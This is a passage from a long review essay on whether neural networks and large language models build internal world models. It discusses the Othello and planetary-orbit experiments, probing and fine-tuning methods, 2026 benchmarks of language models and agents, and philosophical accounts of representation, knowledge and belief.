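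More natural tasks give a much better picture of the same transformer. The researchers fine-tuned it to answer three questions about the board after each move.

| Question | Untrained transformer | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

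Pretraining removed between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the errors. Counting colours correctly is hard without keeping track of flips, so the network evidently carried over something useful about the board from pretraining.

The paper reports that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on these tasks. It gives correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy, but omits their signs. When recalculated from the published tables using the paper's summary score, the correlations are nearly the same size but all negative, which means that networks with better scores did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the effect, but the correlations stay negative without it. In Othello, the scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a network will transfer.

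Vafa's group also hypothesized that, instead of using the full state, a network groups together boards that allow the same next moves, since next-move prediction requires no finer distinctions. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board, some of the wrong boards still had exactly the right legal moves. The pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they did not.

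This fits the neuron-level evidence of local rules, which the paper cites in support. However, boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network that merged boards because they looked alike would produce the same gap. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

### How a network can learn Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how its data was encoded. Each of the 7,000 bins is a separate token with its own random starting vector, so the tokens for 9.99 and 10.01 start out unrelated, and the network has to learn from the data that they are neighbours.

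In the published network, a linear probe could predict a token's coordinate from its vector with an R-squared of about 0.86. Coordinates range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", because a network that can't measure distances can't compute forces. That overstates the case, because the network predicted positions far more accurately than the probe did, so it must have had better information about them in some other form. Liu and colleagues concede that the map could be nonlinear.

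In smaller experiments with a wave in one dimension, they measured how the map's quality depends on the number of training tokens $D$ and of bins $V$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins thus requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

One solution is to skip the bins and give the network the coordinates as numbers. Vafa's group had found that this worked worse. Liu and colleagues explain that this is because small errors build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used numbers beat those that used bins at every amount of data tested.

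When these networks could see 100 past positions, they represented the ellipse, including its length, its width and a vector that gives its orientation, but they still didn't represent forces precisely. When Liu and colleagues let a network see only the last two positions, it represented forces precisely instead of the ellipse.

| Positions the network can see | R-squared for the force | R-squared for the ellipse |
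|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They call the first network Keplerian because it fits a curve to the whole history and extends the curve, and the second Newtonian because it computes the force and uses it to predict the next position. On Andreas's scale, the Keplerian network is closer to an orrery and the Newtonian one to a simulator. The Keplerian network predicted better because a curve fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than a step calculated from two.

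In the original training data, Newton's laws also had no predictive advantage over ellipses. Vafa's group left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse, and they computed the positions by solving Kepler's equation. Systems in which planets disturb each other's orbits would be a fairer test of whether learning to predict orbits leads a network to Newton's laws.

Other work also suggests that networks can predict motion without Newton's variables. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a predictive model on simulated positions and velocities, and found that the frequencies in its activations scale with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues found that models trained on video spread the direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, whereas a physics engine stores it in compact variables.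 They found that this spread-out representation is enough for physical predictions. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video models learn to reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees".

### Whether the added assumptions supply the answer

The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that such biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This is true of smoothness and noise, which would help with almost any moving object. Limiting the network to two positions is different. For short time steps of length $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

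$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and both come directly from the input. The network only has to compute the acceleration $\vec a_i$, which is the force per unit of mass. If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line, it would next reach 14 without gravity, and a network that correctly predicts 13.5 has in effect computed the pull. The restriction builds in the idea that forces change velocities, which was a large part of Newton's discovery, but the network still has to learn that gravity follows an inverse-square law.

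It also works only because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In the original data, star masses varied tenfold, and a planet's next position depends on its star's mass. The network couldn't infer that mass from two positions, so it would need at least a third.

A network can recover more of the physics when its design assumes more. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* cites an earlier network by Lemos and colleagues that found Newton's law of gravity from orbital data after they had built his laws of motion into its design. Liu and colleagues made weaker assumptions, but they only read forces with linear probes and did not obtain a formula, which they list as a limitation. They also did not run the original inductive bias test, so it is still unknown whether their Newtonian network would do better on a new task.

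### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to measure

A second reply is that the fault lies in the test rather than the training. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting force predictions from the trained network, using 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
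|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The network's activations therefore contained much information about forces, but full fine-tuning used it poorly. Neurons in the later layers that had tracked the planet's speed and its distance from the star tracked them less closely after fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues call this erasure, though the correlations fell by only about 0.15. They attribute it to shortcuts the network could take because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, which has only one star, but fits the larger experiment less well, because Vafa's group describes drawing its stars from a wide range of masses.

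The figure of 0.91 is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the test orbits. The comparison also leaves out a network with random parameters, which would show how much any nonlinear processing of the positions helps. The recovered law is only partly Newtonian. Their best formula contains a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover sine term, and in their simplest, $1/(1/r+1.16)$, gravity grows stronger with distance.

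Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of an exploding star, none of the networks predicted well, and linear probes on their activations found little information about the star's energy. Full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task from the fine-tuning data.

Erasure is less likely to explain the Othello scores. When Vafa's group limited fine-tuning to ten steps, the pretrained transformer scored 0.775 for respecting state and 0.585 for distinguishing it. After 500 steps, the scores were 0.714 and 0.629. If longer fine-tuning were erasing a good representation of the board, both scores should have been much better after ten steps.

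The two sides are partly measuring different things. Vafa's group defines a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a predictor. By that definition, the pretrained network and the fine-tuning method together form one learner, which predicts forces badly. A linear probe on the same activations is another learner, and it predicts them much better. The fine-tuning result matters to someone who plans to fine-tune a network in the usual way, but it is weak evidence about what the network represented before fine-tuning.

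But neither reply shows that the network uses the force to predict orbits. An edit in the style of the Othello experiments could test whether it does. Researchers could increase the force represented in the activations. If the predicted path then curved more sharply towards the star, by about the amount Newton's laws require, the network would be using something like a force.

There is some evidence that the representations a probe finds in a network before fine-tuning affect how the network performs afterwards. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that a network's representations before fine-tuning predict how it will generalise, and cites several studies in which fine-tuning mostly made small changes to existing abilities. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers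 on Rubik's Cubes and found that the more accurately a probe could read the cube's state from a network, the more the network gained from later reinforcement learning. However, some of their networks were explicitly trained to predict the cube's state, whereas the orbit network never had to predict a force.

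## Tests of current large language models

Most of the evidence on internal world models comes from small networks trained on one subject, such as Othello or taxi rides through Manhattan. Today's large language models are far bigger. They are trained on text about almost everything, then trained further to follow instructions and reason.

The argument for applying results from small models to large ones is that both have the same basic design and are first trained on the same objective. Nothing in Othello-GPT's design refers to a board. If it forms a representation of one because that helps with prediction, a large model should form something similar wherever tracking a situation helps it predict text. This argument is about what training can produce, and the outcome depends heavily on the data. The taxi networks, for example, learned a good map only when trained on random walks.

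Large models may be more likely than small ones to form world models in some respects and less likely in others. Their training data is much more varied, and a heuristic that works for travel guides may fail on novels or physics textbooks, so general methods may be more useful. But a larger network can also hold more heuristics, and Mitchell thinks that models have little pressure to form abstractions without tight limits on memory. Each subject also makes up only a small part of the data. Few texts contain a complete game of Othello, whereas Othello-GPT was trained on nothing else.

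Many situations described in text are also new. A story may introduce a family that appears nowhere else, so a language model has to work out from the prompt who is related to whom. Several studies from 2026 test this ability.

### Families described in a prompt

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) edited the activations of 11 open models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and the model had to answer questions about others that followed from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most of the 14 settings, which also included age comparisons and biological interactions. They still did so when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on associations with particular names.

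To find out how the models stored a family, the researchers recorded the activations for a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice, that her daughter was Carol, and that Carol was Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family. If the models had stored the relationship as a label on the person, they would have identified Eve as Daisy's daughter. The edit therefore had effects that it did not directly specify. The steering experiments with "above" and "below" did not test for such effects.

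The activations for a name $n$ in a family role $s$ were roughly a sum of two vectors:

$$\mathbf{a}(n,s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

If so, the difference between two roles should be the same vector regardless of the names. The researchers measured this difference with one name, then used it to edit the activations for two other people in a different prompt. In most settings, the models answered as if those two people had swapped roles.

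A further experiment tested whether the models work out each person's position as they read, or store separate links and follow them when asked. The researchers took the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol and replaced the activations for its second statement with those from "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", where Carol is Alice's sister. A model that had worked out Carol's position should then call her a sister, while one that had stored only the link from Beth to Carol should still call her a granddaughter. The models mostly answered "granddaughter", which suggests that they mainly store separate links, though in some conditions, especially with family trees, their answers shifted towards "sister".

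The stored links can contradict each other. After another edit, a model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. Even so, this study is probably the most direct causal evidence that large models build reusable structure for new situations, though its worlds have only three members and two stated links.

### A grid that models encode but fail to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) used larger worlds and got much worse results. They assigned unrelated words to the cells of a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, then prompted the models with the words along a random walk through it. As the list grew, the activations for words in neighbouring cells became more alike, until their arrangement resembled the grid. This happened in all four open models tested, which had 4 to 27 billion parameters.

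The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as "two cells down", only as pairs of words. If "lamp", "river" and "coat" run down one column, the answer for "lamp" is "coat". On the smaller grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time for rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, naming any word that had appeared next to the given word in the walk would score 33 per cent.

Some models scored above 75 per cent on the smaller grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not too hard. The models had therefore encoded the grid and could learn the rule, but mostly failed to combine the two. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a probe can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response.

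The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all reasoning models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These models did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates.

Solved examples in the prompt can make models much more accurate. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 of them before the question. Each example used a different walk and a different arrangement of words on the grid, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, even when the examples used grids of a different shape.

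Probes on three Qwen3 models could decode the grid equally well with and without the examples. But the examples changed which directions in the activations encoded it, and erasing those directions then harmed the predictions more, relative to erasing random directions, than it did without the examples. The comparison with random directions does not rule out that erasing other task-relevant directions would have an equally large effect. Still, the study shows that a model can use a representation under one prompt but not another, so a single failed test is weak evidence that the model cannot use it.

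### Finding a hidden automaton

In both of those studies, the model was given its evidence. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) made the model gather its own. The hidden world is a finite automaton, the kind of machine that Vafa's group used to describe taxi rides, which reads strings of the letters "a" and "b" and accepts some of them. The model may ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton. If the proposal is wrong, the model receives a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

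In one example, the automaton accepted every string with at least one "b". Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed an automaton that accepted nothing, and received "bba" as a counterexample. It then proposed one that accepted everything, and received "aaa". Its third proposal was correct.

The models did far worse on larger automata. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and three models that ran without written reasoning never succeeded. With eight or nine states, no model succeeded more than 25 per cent of the time. Two classic algorithms, L* and TTT, solved every case. Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded, it needed about 46 per cent more queries than TTT.

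To see what went wrong, Menaged and colleagues took the answers the model had collected in each failed run and gave them to standard algorithms. If any algorithm could work out the automaton, the model had enough information but drew the wrong conclusion, and if none could, it had asked the wrong questions. Every model failed in both ways. The models also asked questions whose answers followed from earlier replies. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model asked such questions about 20 per cent of the time.

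These results show that the models had trouble keeping a growing body of evidence consistent. They are much weaker evidence about world models formed in training, because the automata were new to the models. The test also allowed only the two kinds of query. If running code had been allowed, any of the stronger models could probably have written a program that runs L* and used it to solve every case.

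### Predicting what an edit does to a civilisation

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a more complicated world, the strategy game Freeciv, in which three to ten computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight for hundreds of turns. Models read written reports on a game, then forecast visible quantities and events, infer hidden facts such as which civilisation is most aggressive, and predict the effect of an intervention. The benchmark covers 475 worlds and 1,900 points at which a model must make predictions.

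A game can be replayed, so the researchers could measure what an intervention really did. They reloaded a saved game, changed something such as a civilisation's treasury, and compared the outcome with that of an unedited copy. They also made placebo edits that should have had almost no effect. If $d$ is the real effect of an edit and $\hat d$ the effect that the model predicts, the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat d - d|}{\sum |d|}$$

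If an edit gives a civilisation five more cities but a model predicts twelve more, the model has the direction right but scores 1 − 7/5 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 it would score for predicting no effect. Most of the eleven models had this problem.

| Predictor | Score on the main set of worlds |
|---|---|
| Nine of the eleven models | below −0.3 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with an expert manual and tools | 0.13 |
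| Estimated ceiling | 0.39 |

Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but changed their forecasts as much after a placebo as after a real edit. The mere mention of a change seems to have led them to forecast a large effect. Good forecasts of visible quantities also did not reliably go with good inferences about hidden facts or interventions. This is the same gap as the one between predicting orbits and identifying the forces behind them.

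On a combined scale where 100 is the estimated ceiling, the best model scored 29 and the version with the manual scored 51. The manual combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. Part of the shortfall therefore came from not knowing this particular game, which Li, Yu and colleagues had modified to make hidden traits matter more. The two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran at medium reasoning effort on a tenth of the benchmark, so their scores may not be the best they could do.

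### Physics calculations and a humanoid robot

The strongest systems of late 2026 are newer than the models in these tests, and they succeed at tasks that look impossible without some grasp of the world. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers tested agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools. Each agent could write and run scripts but received no human hints. The researchers ran each agent once with web search and once without.

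| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's other answers wrong, then found that the experts' own solutions contained the errors.

One problem asks for a quantity from the theory of black holes in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, so an agent has to adapt the equations and solve the new ones numerically. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, as one would expect of a system that retrieves near matches.

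Memory still contributes a great deal. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, yet removing web search made little difference. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. Some experts had used AI tools on their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked. The problems were also "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a new case. In the researchers' experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier problem when the first proves too hard.

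The one problem that no agent solved was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. This resembles Newton's task of finding the law behind Kepler's ellipses, but the solution also depended on wordplay in the prompt, so little can be inferred from the failure.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well a language model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. Its score comes from ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

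Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places on the company's index of robot skill, ahead of systems designed for robot control. On five benchmarks that the company has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. The language model's contribution to the skill depends on the set-up. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

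### Which sceptical claims still stand

The physics results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of "approximate retrieval", in which a model finds a memorised answer to a similar question and changes the wording. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the model retrieves a method and adapts it. But much human work in physics also fits that description, and Chandra and colleagues note that supervisors often assign such exercises to new graduate students.

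*Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, a forum post about an article by Samuel Greengard, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on using language models as robot brains: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." This now looks wrong as a prediction about usefulness, but it is more accurate as a claim about balance and joint control, which Anthropic's team found that language models still mostly can't manage alone.

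LeCun and Browning's claim that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence is harder to judge, because current systems no longer fit its premise. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that agents such as Claude grew out of language models but no longer work only with text. Their success therefore can't show how far text alone would have been enough, but it does show that starting from a language model was not the dead end many sceptics expected.

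These results don't establish how the models solve the problems. Llama3-8B gets short sums right, apparently by combining the outputs of many heuristics, and a model could choose methods for physics problems in the same way and use a script for the calculation. Success on 49 new problems from many fields makes a collection of narrow heuristics less plausible, because they would have to combine correctly in cases nobody had seen. But a count of correct answers can't distinguish a compact model of the physics from a very large and well-coordinated set of heuristics.

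### When the state is on the page

Othello-GPT outputs only moves, so any board state it tracks must be in its activations. A reasoning model, by contrast, can write "the taxi is now at the corner of Broadway and 42nd Street" after every turn. A probe that then finds the taxi's position in the activations may only be detecting what the model wrote. Under the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this would not count as a *learned* world model, because the position is easy to extract from the network's input text. Each new sentence also lets the network start from the last written position instead of recomputing it from the beginning of the route.

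When a language model can use tools, its world model can be a separate program. *Tycho* (2026) does this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The models in the humanoid test also rely on external memory. They carry only their notes and code from practice into the new scenes, so anything they learned about a task is lost unless they wrote it down.

Whether a world model is internal hardly matters to someone who only wants a system that works. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, judges a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. Some new tests examine the map that a model writes down. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) includes a task in which models turn written navigation logs into a grid or another structured map. *Theory of Space* (2026) has agents explore a space and write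 out their map as they go, then checks whether their record of what is in view agrees with the overall layout. This tests the written map for consistency, but a good result would not show that the activations contain a similar map.

The written reasoning is also not a dependable record of what happens inside a model. When Lepori and colleagues removed the chain of thought from the Gemini models, Pro always did worse, but Flash sometimes did substantially better. Qin and colleagues did not let their models reason in writing. They point out that a model doing so could revise its map with every sentence, which would make it hard to separate building the map from using it.

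Researchers could test whether an agent relies on its written notes or on an internal record of the state by changing the notes. Suppose an agent sees a cup on the second shelf and writes that down, and researchers change the note to say the third. If the agent then reaches for the third shelf, it is relying on the note. If it reaches for the second, researchers could edit the activations from the original observation, as in the family experiments, to test whether it is relying on an internal record of where the cup was.

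## When an internal structure counts as representation or understanding

If editing an agent's internal record of the cup sent the agent to the wrong shelf, researchers would know that the record exists and that the agent relies on it, but they could still disagree about what to call it. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that machine-learning researchers often use "representation" loosely for any activation pattern that correlates with something in the input. Philosophers usually require more than a correlation before they call something a representation.

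A structural representation is a structure that helps something succeed because it matches what it stands for, so structural correspondence alone is not enough. A tree grows a wide ring in a wet year and a narrow one in a dry year, so its rings match the history of local rainfall, but the tree does not use this match. A paper map in a drawer matches the streets of a town, as its maker intended, but nobody's success depends on it while it stays there. The map becomes a structural representation when a walker follows it, because reaching the right place then depends on the map's accuracy.

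Understanding requires more than representation. A walker who finds a bridge closed and works out another route understands how the parts of the town fit together and can apply this to a new situation. A map of the town has no such understanding. A network's structures are harder to judge than a map because no one intended them to represent anything.

### When a system exploits a match

A correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. If $f$ is the pairing, $R$ a relation between states and $S$ a relation between things, then

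$$R(a,b) \iff S\big(f(a),f(b)\big)$$

For the tree, $R$ is "wider than" and $S$ is "wetter than". The condition is easy to satisfy if $R$ can be any relation. Someone could pair ten arbitrary activation patterns with ten cities and call two patterns "linked" whenever their cities share a border. The patterns would then match the map perfectly, but only because "linked" was defined to make them match.

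The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires an exploitable isomorphism, a match the system can use. Williams (2025) divides this into two requirements in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, since published in *Mind & Language*.

- *Causal sensitivity:* later processing must respond to the internal relations. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades.
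- *Success relevance:* the system must succeed at its tasks because of the match. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the brain responds to those distances, the asteroids don't explain how the frog catches flies.

Place cells in a rat's brain may meet both conditions. Each is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly. In several models of route planning, the brain runs this network while the rat isn't moving through those places, and uses the links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal.

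Othello-GPT is another good candidate, since editing its internal board changes its moves in line with the rules, and its moves are legal because that board is accurate. Millière and Buckner call it a paradigm of a minimal world model, but say it falls short of a stricter standard because nobody has shown that it uses the board to play out future moves and compare the results. Beckmann's group made a similar case for the taxi network trained on random walks.

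### Whether text can give a model content about the world

A language model trained only on text may also fail to represent the things its words refer to. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. Bender and Koller's intuition is that the octopus would not know what "coconut" refers to, because it has never connected the word with a coconut. Williams finds the same problem in Shea's account. If a model's tasks involve only text, whether its internal structure matches real coconuts may be as irrelevant to its success as the asteroids are to the frog's.

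The circle of months in word statistics shows how such an irrelevant match could arise. Word use reflects the calendar, so a structure that a model uses only because it matches word use will also match the calendar. Ruling this out requires knowing what counts as success for the model. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people have not heard yet. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

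Williams answers the question by looking at which outcomes shaped the system's behaviour. A frog snaps at small black flying things because they have usually been food, so catching a pellet is a mistake. Next-word training rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for being true, so naming Australia's capital correctly becomes part of the model's task. This depends on the raters, because a rater who believes the capital is Sydney will reward the wrong answer.

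A model trained only to predict text could still use a match between its activations and real geography to make its predictions. Williams proposes testing this with cases where geography and word use differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers would adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals, then separately to fit the word statistics more closely, and see which change helped more.

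Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams has reservations because Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although the models' training had rewarded only prediction, and because they didn't try the same edits on a match between activations and word statistics.

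Othello can't show whether a model represents the board or only patterns in the text. A position determines which lists of moves can legally follow, and those lists usually determine the position. An internal structure that matches the board therefore also matches a pattern in the text, and no edit to the structure can strengthen one match without strengthening the other. Othello-GPT clearly exploits such a structure, but it is a poor guide to whether text-trained models represent anything beyond text. Williams concludes that this is a real possibility, but that experiments have not yet settled the question.

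### Being wrong about something

Unlike a mere causal link, a representation can also be mistaken. If bees sometimes trigger the same neural state in a frog as flies do, one could say the state means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Millière and Buckner argue that probes and edits don't rule out such readings by themselves. These methods show that a state carries information and affects behaviour, but a theory has to supply the standard for when the state is correct. Like Williams, Millière and Buckner look for that standard in the history of selection, which for a network is its training.

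Once researchers have a standard for when an internal representation is correct, they can look for errors. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If a probe of the model's activations at that point classifies the subject as plural, the model may have misrepresented it. Researchers can then change the activations so that the probe classifies the subject as singular. If the model now writes "is", they have evidence that the misrepresentation caused the error.

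The repairs to the taxi network resemble this test. They suggest that the network made some of its illegal moves because it misrepresented the taxi's location, not because it had no map.

### Whether language models know anything

Yildirim and Paul, whose strict definition of a world model appeared at the start, also considered what language models know in *From task structures to world models* (2023).

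1. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can answer a wide enough range of prompts well, often with answers that are roughly true and relevant.
2. Language models can do this, partly by inferring what task a text poses, such as translation or summary, and predicting words to suit it.
3. People have worldly knowledge, which means that they use a world model to grasp what a statement is about.
4. Predicting text involves compressing it, and compression can recover the process that produced the text. Othello-GPT shows that this can happen.
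5. People's experience of the world is part of what produces text, so a language model's instrumental knowledge may include some worldly knowledge.

They expected the share of worldly knowledge to be small in most realistic settings. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, it correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. With "sphere" and "cube" in place of "ball" and "box", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggested that it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for rarer phrases. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the example shows how a model can have instrumental knowledge without much worldly knowledge. Machine translation may be another case, since a system could match phrases across languages without modelling what they describe.

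Yildirim and Paul also had doubts about generalising from Othello. The networks trained on it saw a huge number of games from a small domain, and every square had its own token, whereas words in ordinary text don't correspond so neatly to parts of the world. Full world models can take a lot of computation to run. A language model might therefore learn only as much about the world as is worthwhile for its frequent tasks, just as a person can predict whether a liquid will flow left or right without simulating every splash.

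*Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published both their article and a reply, *LLMs don't know anything*, in which Goddu, Noë and Thompson make a very different argument.

1. Tools know nothing. A map doesn't know the way home, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it.
2. Language models are tools, which perform people's tasks and have none of their own.
3. Predicting what comes next can't provide a grasp of causes. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light repeat on a wall can predict green without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence.
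4. Only agents can know things, and language models aren't agents.
5. Language models therefore know nothing.

They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists normally use for what people and animals learn from the consequences of their own actions.

Yildirim and Paul could agree with Goddu and colleagues on every measurement of Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether knowledge requires an agent with aims of its own. Yildirim and Paul define one kind of knowledge by ability and another by the use of a world model, and neither definition mentions such aims. Goddu and colleagues hold that a system without aims of its own can't know anything, however well it performs.

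A map needs a separate reader, while Othello-GPT contains both an encoding of the board and the layers that use it, which weakens the comparison between them. But a thermostat also responds to its own thermometer, and few people would say it knows the temperature. The tool argument therefore depends on the premise about agency.

The premise about causes can be partly tested. Besides sequences like the lights on the wall, text records what people did and what happened as a result, and a model might learn from such records to predict what an action would change. The Freeciv benchmark tests this ability, and most models did badly. Goddu and colleagues could reply that even perfect predictions wouldn't amount to grasping what it is to make something happen, but then measuring a model's predictions would no longer test the premise.

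Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that critics often call language models "just" predictors without specifying what they lack. That complaint doesn't apply to this reply, which says they lack agency and causal understanding. Whether current systems lack agency depends on the definition. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that an agent is a system that can learn to select outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this definition. Goddu and colleagues would probably find it too weak, because they describe human learners as social, biological organisms acting on their own needs.

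### Beliefs and desires

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) separate representation from belief. They collect five conditions from rival theories of representation: internal states should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, and they think there is quite strong evidence that these models represent the world. Williams is more cautious because a model can exploit word statistics that happen to mirror the world.

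Beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. A person who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital will normally rely on that belief when answering a quiz, addressing a letter to the government or correcting a friend. If a model's answer changes with the wording of the prompt, it is hard to attribute any one belief to it. Goldstein and Levinstein find signs of stable goals in how models play games, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

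Looking inside a model has not yet settled the dispute. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Levinstein and Herrmann of probes trained to distinguish statements that a model represents as true from those it represents as false. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably learned to detect a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

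The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think people can attribute beliefs to a chatbot without probing its internal structure. People routinely say that a chatbot answered their question, and they mean it literally. Cappelen and Dever take this as good initial evidence that the chatbot did answer, and they hold that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. On their view, when a probe finds no beliefs, it has missed ones that people already have reason to attribute.

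### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no question about understanding with three grades.

| Grade | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | Text in several languages and photographs all activate one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
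| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many facts through a general rule | A compact circuit replaces memorised answers |

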